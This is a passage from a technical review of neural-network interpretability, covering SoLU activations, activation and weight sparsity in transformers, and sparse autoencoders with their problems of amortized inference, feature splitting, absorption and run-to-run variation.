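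In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33 to 42 per cent, a difference of about five units out of 60, which could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so SoLU itself may account for only part of the improvement.

The normalization also undoes much of the competition. Drives of (1, 1, 0, 0) give SoLU activities of (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), a vector about a seventh as long as the one produced by drives of (4, 0, 0, 0). Layer normalization makes the two vectors equally long, at (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). A pattern spread over two units therefore reaches the next layer as strongly as one concentrated in a single unit.

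This is true in general because the sum in the SoLU formula is the same for every unit, so it cancels when the normalization divides by the standard deviation. The model computes exactly what it would if each unit's activity were xᵢe^(xᵢ), with no inhibition from other units before the normalization. The inhibition affects only the activities measured before that step.

Elhage and colleagues found signs that the models used this route. One of them classified about a thousand responses of a unit that seemed to detect the words "left" and "right". Far more of the weak responses were to unrelated text after normalization than before it. The test was informal and not blind, but they thought the effect was too large to dismiss. They concluded that SoLU aligns some features with units and may hide others in weak activities, where they are harder to find than in an ordinary model.

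They later also became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability, because it covers only strong responses. A unit can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several others when weakly active, so a function that favors large activities could improve the measure without changing the unit's weak responses.

### Few active units without competition

Transformers have few active hidden units even when trained without added competition or a sparsity penalty. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) counted the active units in transformers with ReLU activations. About half of the units are active before training. After training, an average of 3.0 per cent of the 3,072 units in each hidden layer were active in T5-Base, a language model (about 92 units), and 6.3 per cent in ViT-B/16, an image classifier (about 194 units). T5-Base is nearly as sparse as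 Rehn and Sommer's model of V1, in which about 2.5 per cent of the units were active.

In one layer of T5, about 93.5 per cent of the units were active for less than a tenth of the tokens, and none was dead. The averages therefore did not come from a few units that were always active, and the layer had both population and lifetime sparseness. Larger models had a smaller share of active units.

Yet many neurons in transformers are polysemantic. In a small language model, for instance, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In the SoLU experiments, about two thirds of the units in the ordinary GELU models failed the interpretability test, though a unit could also fail because its meaning was too subtle to find in two minutes. Problems of this kind led Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), to train a sparse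 autoencoder on a finished transformer and look for features outside the unit axes.

How often the units are active makes it unlikely that each one detects a single feature. In the layer of T5 that Li and colleagues examined, 99 per cent of the units were active for more than 1 in 100 tokens. Many features that a language model represents, such as a particular surname, are far rarer than that. A unit that responded only to such a feature would be active far less often than almost any unit in the layer.

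Other experiments by Li and colleagues show that little can be inferred about features from sparse activity. When they trained the image classifier on random labels, fewer than 10 per cent of the units in every layer were active. Activity was also sparse when they replaced the images with random pixels, which contain no edges or objects to detect. They suspect that training causes the sparsity, and they proved for a simplified network that the first steps of training reduce activity.

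These transformers are a counterexample to the idea that sparse activity leads to single-feature units. People often expected the units in older networks to be meaningful because their activity was sparse, but a trained transformer can be just as sparse without its units each representing a single feature. The transformers are not direct evidence against competition, because their units do not compete.

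### Specialized units without a penalty

Units can also come to represent single features when nothing makes them compete or keeps their activity sparse. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, using artificial data so that they could compare the units with the true features.

Each input has 60 numbers and belongs to one of 25 equally common clusters. The first 25 numbers indicate the cluster. In cluster 3, for example, the third number is close to 1 and the other 24 are close to 0. The next 25 numbers vary randomly, but only one of them affects the target in each cluster. In cluster 3, the target is a function of the 28th number, such as its sine. The last ten numbers are irrelevant. A network with one hidden layer of 4,096 units learns to predict the target from the inputs alone.

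A unit is specialized if its weights lie almost entirely on the two numbers that matter for one cluster. Its score is the length of that part of the weight vector divided by the length of the whole vector, and the threshold is 0.9. For example, if a weight vector of length 1 has a weight of 0.6 on the third number and 0.7 on the 28th, and those two numbers matter for one cluster, the score is √(0.36 + 0.49) = 0.92, so the unit is specialized. Weight vectors with random directions produce essentially no specialized units.

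A specialized unit can still respond to other clusters. For inputs from cluster 3, the unit in this example, without a bias, has a drive of about 0.6 plus 0.7 times the 28th number. For inputs from other clusters, the drive is about 0.7 times the 28th number, which is positive about half the time. Abedsoltan and colleagues therefore used a separate monosemanticity score, the share of a unit's squared activity that comes from its own cluster. A unit that responded equally to all clusters would score 0.04.

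They compared four activation functions, two of which (ReGLU and SwiGLU) multiply two weighted sums together. They counted units as active if they belonged to the smallest set that accounted for 99.9 per cent of the layer's importance to the output:

| Activation function | Active units | Specialized, as a share of active units | Average monosemanticity score of specialized units | Specialized units that score above 0.5 |
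|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 0.65 | 65.7% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 0.44 | 45.7% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 0.95 | 95.6% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 0.67 | 71.8% |

The difference between ReLU and GELU is smaller than it looks. The ReLU network has about 610 specialized units and the GELU network about 335, but the ReLU network uses nine times as many units in total. GELU's specialized units are also less exclusive. Specialized units that score above 0.5 make up about 10 per cent of the active units with ReLU and 36 per cent with GELU. Alignment is again a separate property from having one feature per unit, since the activation function that does best on alignment does worst on having one feature per unit.

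In a harder version with 50 clusters and overlapping directions, 22 per cent of the active ReLU units were specialized, and almost all of these scored above 0.5. For GELU, 75 per cent were specialized, and about two thirds of these scored above 0.5.

Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved, for a simplified version of the task, that units specialize early in training if their starting weights are small enough. The network's output is then close to zero, so the units hardly affect one another. Each unit turns toward a direction where its activity correlates strongly with the target. Directions that mix clusters are unstable, so the unit almost always ends up aligned with one cluster. Brito and Gerstner's account of how a single unit comes to detect an edge is much like this, except that the shape of the input distribution, rather than the target, determines which directions are favorable.

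Because the units choose independently, many of them choose the same cluster. By the theorem, 196 units are enough to cover all 25 clusters with a probability of at least 99 per cent. The theorem concerns only the direction of the weights and does not establish whether a unit responds only to its cluster.

The data favor specialization. Each input belongs to exactly one cluster, and each cluster needs its own rule, so mixing clusters in one unit does not help the task. The network also has over 160 units per cluster, so it has no shortage of units that would lead to superposition.

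### Sparse connections

Another approach makes the connections sparse instead of the activities. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) class both as ways to make a network interpretable by design. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and in their sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

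Sparse connections favor the unit axes for much the same reason as an L1 penalty on activity. If a feature lies along one unit's axis, a unit in the next layer can read it through a single weight. If we rotate the layer by 45 degrees in the plane of two units, the weights (1, 0) become (0.71, 0.71), so reading the same feature takes two weights. If the feature were spread over 1,000 units, reading it would take 1,000 weights. Limiting the number of weights therefore makes some directions harder to read than others, whereas networks trained by backpropagation can normally read all directions equally easily.

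Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks. For each one, they searched for the smallest set of units and connections (a circuit) that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit has one unit that is active for both single and double opening marks, and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's activity to the place where the quoted text should end. The second unit represents opposite features by the sign of its activity, like a sparse-coding unit that can add a bright bar or a dark one.

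In another circuit, the strength of a single channel represented how deeply a list was nested inside other lists. The model calculated this strength as an average over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that it would fall in very long lists and cause mistakes, and the model did make those mistakes. Correctly predicting a failure that nobody had seen is stronger evidence of what a unit represents than a set of passages that activate it.

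However, when the researchers tested units from the quotation circuit on all kinds of code, only some responded to a single feature. In more complicated tasks, concepts were often spread over several units that also had other functions, though less so than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful in the models, or that their layers, with thousands of units, are still too narrow.

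The models also included mild competition, in which only the largest quarter of the activities at each point could be nonzero. Some competition improved the results, but too much worsened the trade-off between performance and circuit size. Making the weights sparser also made activity in the residual stream more sharply peaked. The main disadvantage of these models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

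In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether single weights in such models also have a meaning. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those tokens. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25 per cent, and the rule applied to no more than half of all tokens. In one model, for instance, a weight mattered mainly around words such as "called" and "shouted".

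They tested Gao and colleagues' model, a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model:

| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on the text used to write the rule | Nonzero weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Python code, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Simple stories, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Simple stories, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
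| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the best comparison, because they differ mainly in the sparsity of their weights. The drop on new text also shows how easily a description can fit by chance, since nearly all of the apparently meaningful weights in Pythia-70m failed the stricter test. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights have no reliable short description, and a weight with a clear function can still connect two units that each have several functions.

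### Which conditions remain

The older networks combined competition with a learning rule that depended directly on the input, and many of them also had to reconstruct it. In the clearest experiments, they had enough units for the features too. The later networks keep different parts of this combination:

| Network | Competition between units | Must reconstruct its input | Known to have enough units | Single units |
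|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of two | Yes | No | No | Carry little of the class information alone |
| k-sparse and winner-take-all autoencoders | Yes | Yes | No | Detect parts whose size depends on the sparsity limit |
| SoLU with layer normalization | Partly undone | No | No | More often seem to have one meaning when strongly active |
| Ordinary transformers | No | No | No | Often polysemantic, despite sparse activity |
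| Networks trained on 25 clusters | No | No | Yes | Many specialize, and some respond mainly to one cluster |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Mild | No | No | Some have one meaning and others several |

The autoencoders are the most similar to the older models, and their units are the most similar to those models' units. Among the networks trained for a task, competition does not predict whether single units become feature detectors. Units in blocks of two compete strictly, yet the class of an image depends on the whole pattern of active units. The networks trained on 25 clusters have no competition, but many of their units specialize because the networks have spare units and the task treats each cluster differently.

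SoLU provides the most direct test in large language models, because Elhage and colleagues compared models with and without it that were otherwise almost the same. Competition without normalization made the models perform worse, as expected if they need more features than they have units. Adding normalization restored performance, but signs of features that were not aligned with single units also returned. Weight-sparse transformers avoid part of this problem by making mixed directions harder to read, but they require more computation. The fourth premise therefore fails for ordinary language models, and adding competition to their hidden units restores only one of the conditions that the older networks met.

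## Sparse autoencoders as sparse coding of a network's activity

Researchers more often add competition after a language model is trained than change how it trains. They record the activity of one layer on a large amount of text, then train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct that activity through a wide hidden layer in which few units are active at once. They treat these hidden units, rather than the original neurons, as the features. This restores much of what the older networks had, because the units compete, together they must reconstruct the input, and the designer can include as many as a computer can train.

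### The L1 and top-k forms

Let h be the activity vector of the original layer. Each unit i of the autoencoder has encoder weights eᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a basis function dᵢ, which is a pattern of activity over the original neurons. In the L1 form,

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)
ĥ = c + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ
loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

where zᵢ is the unit's activity, ĥ is the reconstruction and c is a constant vector. Each basis function has length 1, as in Hoyer's model.

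The top-k form replaces the L1 penalty with Makhzani and Frey's rule of keeping only the k largest activities. This also avoids a problem with the L1 penalty, which tends to shrink activities below their true values.

The L1 form has nearly the same objective as the 1996 model of photographs, but finds the activities differently:

| | Olshausen and Field's network | L1 sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
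| Input | Filtered patches of photographs | Activity of a layer in a trained network |
| Reconstruction | Sum of basis functions times activities | The same, plus a constant |
| Cost of activity | A penalty on each unit's activity | The same, using the L1 penalty |
| Sign of activities | Positive or negative | Never negative |
| Finding the activities | Settling, with lateral inhibition, for each image | One pass through learned encoder weights |

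### The added units and the original neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoder on a one-layer transformer, breaking down the activity of its 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, each a weighted combination of neurons. One of the researchers rated how interpretable neurons and features were, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, meaning the rater had a confident, specific and consistent explanation for it.

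Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that a method that looks for directions with sparse activity should have a chance of recovering features, because superposition depends on features being rarely active. Researchers soon applied sparse autoencoders to much larger models. Leo Gao and colleagues trained a top-k autoencoder with 16 million units on the activity of GPT-4, according to *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024).

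Competition in the added layer does produce units that people can interpret, as it did in the older networks. But the same result is evidence against inferring from sparsity that each of the original neurons detects one feature. If each did, the neuron axes would have been good basis functions, and raters would have found the neurons about as easy to explain as the added units. The number of added units is weaker evidence. It doesn't show that the layer represents 4,000 features, because the designers chose the width and a wider autoencoder can split one feature among several units.

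### One pass in place of settling

In the 1996 network, active units inhibit one another until their activities settle. If all activities start at zero, there is no inhibition at the first step, so each unit responds only to its own drive, minus the penalty. A sparse autoencoder's encoder has the same form as this first step. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) derives the encoder as a single update of a sparse-coding network from a learned starting code. The starting code is the same for every input, so any inhibition it causes is constant and becomes part of each unit's bias. The autoencoder lacks the later steps, in which inhibition depends on the current input.

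Training can store some of the missing subtraction in the encoder weights, as independent component analysis does, but fixed weights are not enough when there are more units than dimensions. For example, with the basis functions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the sparsest code has the diagonal unit active for the input (s, s) and silent for (s, 0) and (0, s), whatever the strength s. In a ReLU encoder, this unit's drive is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The unit is silent for (s, 0) at very large s only if w₁ is zero or negative, and at tiny s only if b is zero or negative. Similarly, it is silent for (0, s) at very large s only if w₂ is zero or negative. The drive for (s, s) then cannot be positive, so no choice of weights gives the right code.

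O'Neill and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If there are more features than dimensions, at least two features can be present together, and an ideal method could still recover them, then an encoder with one layer of weights must get some inputs wrong. They call this loss the amortization gap, because the encoder learns a general way to find codes during training instead of searching for the best code for each input.

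The argument about the diagonal unit doesn't apply to a top-k layer, because whether a unit is active also depends on the other units' drives. Suppose the encoder weights equal the basis functions. With k = 1, the input (1, 0) gives drives of 1, 0 and 0.71, and the input (1, 1) gives 1, 1 and 1.41, so the layer selects the right unit each time. But the input (2, 1) requires two active units, the first at 1 and the diagonal one at 1.41. With k = 2, the layer selects these two, but top-k competition doesn't remove the part of each drive that another unit already accounts for. The units stay at their full drives of 2 and 2.12, and the reconstruction is (3.5, 1.5) instead of (2, 1).

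### Restoring the inhibition

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap between sparse coding and a sparse autoencoder on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, with three features present at a time. When each method had to learn both the basis functions and the activities, sparse coding with iterative settling matched the true activities over 10 per cent better than the autoencoder.

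The advantage did not carry over to a language model. The researchers trained three networks of 16,896 units on a 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2 Small: an ordinary autoencoder, one with lateral inhibition, and one whose encoder had an extra hidden layer. A language model described 500 units from each network, and a second copy used the descriptions to predict which words would activate them. The median score was about 0.6 out of 1 for both the ordinary autoencoder and the network with inhibition, and 0.83 for the network with the deeper encoder. The test shows that an encoder can do better than the ordinary one without inhibition, but it doesn't show that inhibition is useless, because O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they had not tuned the inhibitory network well enough.

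The learned basis functions may matter more than the encoder. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, trained autoencoders on artificial data that left out certain combinations of features, then tested them on those combinations. When they kept each autoencoder's basis functions but replaced its encoder with an iterative method, recovery of the features hardly improved. When they gave the same method the true basis functions, a simple classifier applied to its activities was about 97 per cent accurate on the new combinations, even with 10,000 features. The autoencoders' basis functions pointed in the wrong directions, and the iterative method could not correct for this.

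Sparse coding with learned basis functions did well in tests with up to 500 features, but at 10,000 features the correlation between the learned and true features fell to about 0.3. On eight text-classification tasks using activity from Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, a classifier was right 95.8 per cent of the time with the sparse codes, 94.6 per cent with codes from a top-k autoencoder and 95.6 per cent with the original activity. Neither code therefore improved much on the original activity.

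*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports larger gains from iterative inference with fixed basis functions, but on a different measure. In its most compressed autoencoders, replacing the encoder with iterative inference raised the share of the language model's predictive performance preserved after reconstruction by about 7 percentage points for a Qwen model and 12 for a Llama model. The two results are compatible because iterative inference can describe the activity more accurately with the same basis functions, even if they are not the true features.

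Inference and learning also affect each other during training, since a unit's basis function changes in proportion to its activity. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, including Olshausen, therefore changed both in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). Their network has no encoder. Its units are on or off with some probability, they inhibit one another according to the overlap between their basis functions, and the learning rule is designed to let rare features develop as fast as common ones. On artificial data, removing the lateral connections made the network recover fewer of the true features as those features overlapped more.

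Vafaii and colleagues then compared networks of 524,288 units on activity from Gemma-2-2B. One test measured how well researchers could change a single attribute in the model, such as a city's country, without disturbing others. The new network scored 0.827, and the best one-pass autoencoder with the same training budget scored 0.748. Another test measured how accurately one unit could detect a concept. The new network reached 78.9 per cent, and the best one-pass autoencoder reached 77.4 per cent. An older iterative method with a standard learning rule did worse than both on the two tests, scoring 0.685 and 75.1 per cent. Settling alone therefore does not explain the improvement, and it makes the network slower to run.

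Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute several faults, including dead units, to the one-pass encoder, and report that these became less severe when they relied on the encoder less. However, Vafaii and colleagues, reviewing the results, note that inference without the encoder worsened feature splitting in one autoencoder and produced more dead units in another.

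### Splitting and absorption

Not every unit added to an autoencoder represents a new feature. Some units die (up to half in a poorly tuned autoencoder, according to Barez and colleagues), and others split a feature that a smaller autoencoder represents with one unit. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation unit that splits into units for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

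The L1 penalty does not prevent feature splitting. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models splitting as several units sharing the original unit's basis function and dividing its inputs between them. Only one is active for any input, with the same activity as before, so neither the reconstruction nor the penalty changes. If each new unit then adjusts its basis function to fit its own inputs more closely, the reconstruction error falls. The training objective therefore favors splitting features in a large autoencoder.

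Splitting is sometimes an improvement. Barez and colleagues describe a unit for the word "bank" that becomes one unit for investment banks and another for river banks. But splitting cannot give every concept its own unit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) that one ReLU unit can respond to all examples of a concept and nothing else only if a flat boundary separates those examples from all other inputs. If the examples lie at 2 on a line and other inputs lie at 1 and 3, no single unit can pick out the examples. Two units can do it together, one active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5, because 2 is the only one of these inputs that activates both.

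A general feature can also keep its unit but undergo absorption, in which the unit fails to activate on some inputs that have the feature. This happens because merging features that occur together lowers the L1 penalty. Barez and colleagues describe a unit for words that start with S that does not activate for "short", because another unit represents that word and its basis function includes part of the "starts with S" direction. A top-k limit also favors merging, since a merged unit uses one of the k places instead of two.

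First letters make a convenient test because the right answer is known for every word. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a procedure in which researchers train a simple classifier to find the direction for a letter in the original activity, then identify the units that best detect that letter and count the words these units miss. They consider a feature split if using an additional unit raises the detection score by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Looking only at a unit's strongest responses would not reveal an absorbed feature, because the words that do activate the "starts with S" unit all start with S.

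*C²R* (2026) proposes a penalty that adds up, over all units, the square root of the sum of each unit's squared activities in a batch of inputs. If one unit has an activity of 1 for four inputs, the penalty is √4 = 2. If two units each have an activity of 1 for two of those inputs, it is √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83. The L1 penalty is 4 in both cases, so unlike L1, the new penalty favors keeping the feature in one unit. Its derivation requires the general feature to be strong enough relative to what distinguishes the specific one, and this held for 88.1 per cent of 4,555 pairs of units affected by absorption.

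### Different features from the same data

The random starting weights also affect what the units detect. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 units on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random seeds. The runs shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Autoencoders with a top-k rule, a stricter form of competition than an L1 penalty, agreed less between runs, even at equal sparsity. Barez and colleagues, summarizing the wider evidence, report that agreement is often below 50 per cent. Rare features vary more between runs than frequent ones with a clear meaning, which tend to reappear.

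These differences between runs are hard to reconcile with the idea that each unit detects a feature that already existed in the network's activity. Two runs that learn different features cannot both have met the conditions of Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem. Feature splitting may explain some of the differences, since two runs could split the same general feature in different ways, much as Rumelhart and Zipser's units divided a grid along different borders.

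Defenders of the approach blame the autoencoders rather than the theory. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) suggests that poor inference and incomplete optimization could keep the autoencoders from finding a unique solution even though one exists. The results with known features give this some support, because iterative inference succeeded there once it had the right basis functions. But nobody has shown that a language model's activity meets the theorem's conditions. In a theoretical analysis, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues find that standard autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features unless these are extremely sparse. If that is right, the autoencoders would miss many features even where a unique solution exists.

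### Autoencoders on random transformers

A more basic control tests whether readable units depend on anything the original network has learned. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of transformers with random weights. The resulting units scored about as high on automated measures of interpretability as units from trained transformers.

Part of the explanation may be that text is already sparse. Any passage contains only a few of the possible words and topics, and even a random network can give different words different patterns of activity. An autoencoder could then learn a unit for a particular word even if the network had learned nothing about it. Olshausen and Field's network showed a milder version of this effect, since its activities were already sparse when its basis functions were random.

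The control means that a good description of what activates a unit is not enough to show that the trained network represents or uses that feature. It does not show that the units found in trained transformers are meaningless. The natural next step is to intervene on the features and test for changes in learned behavior, which a random transformer lacks. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing a feature removes the corresponding concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the expected behavior, and whether other concepts stay unaffected. Vafaii and colleagues' test of changing one attribute at a time is also an intervention.

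People can interpret the added units, but the control means that this tells us less about what the transformer has learned than it seemed to. The original neurons' low scores still count against the idea that each neuron detects one feature.

### New sparsity rules and new scores

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, combined the two kinds of sparsity by adding an L1 penalty to a top-k autoencoder. The penalty applies only to the activity of units outside the top k. This activity has no effect on the reconstruction, so without the penalty, training does little to reduce it. The penalty pushes a unit to respond strongly or hardly at all.

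They tested autoencoders with 8,192 units on the activity of three image models. Their main score measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to one another. With k = 32, the new penalty raised the average score from 0.346 to 0.474 for an ordinary vision transformer trained on labeled photographs, and the reconstruction was as good as before. For CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the average rose only from 0.498 to 0.526. Changing k had a larger effect. Without the penalty, raising k from 32 to 128 in the vision transformer's autoencoder lowered the score from 0.346 to 0.155.

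Jacquier and colleagues also measured the share of images activating a unit that belonged to its most common class. For the vision transformer, the average share rose from 24 to 38 per cent. Most of the images that activate a typical unit still come from other classes, but a unit that detects wheels or grass could score low on this measure and still have a single clear meaning.

The similarity score depends on which network is used to measure how alike two images are. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that some networks give high similarity scores to almost any pair of images. The average similarity between two images was 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3, another image model, and units scored higher with CLIP. Scores from different networks are therefore not comparable, but Jacquier and colleagues' comparisons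 with and without the penalty avoid this problem as long as the same network is used for both.

Filus and Pokuciński's alternative needs no judge. For each pair of images that activate a unit, it divides the number of units active for both images by the number active for either. If one image activates units 1, 2 and 3 and the other activates units 1, 2 and 4, the result is 2/4 = 0.5. A unit's score is the average over such pairs. For autoencoders trained on DINOv3, the correlation with the older score was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 versions. But units score highly when their images are alike in every respect, so a unit that responded to red in any kind of scene would score poorly, even though it detected a single feature.
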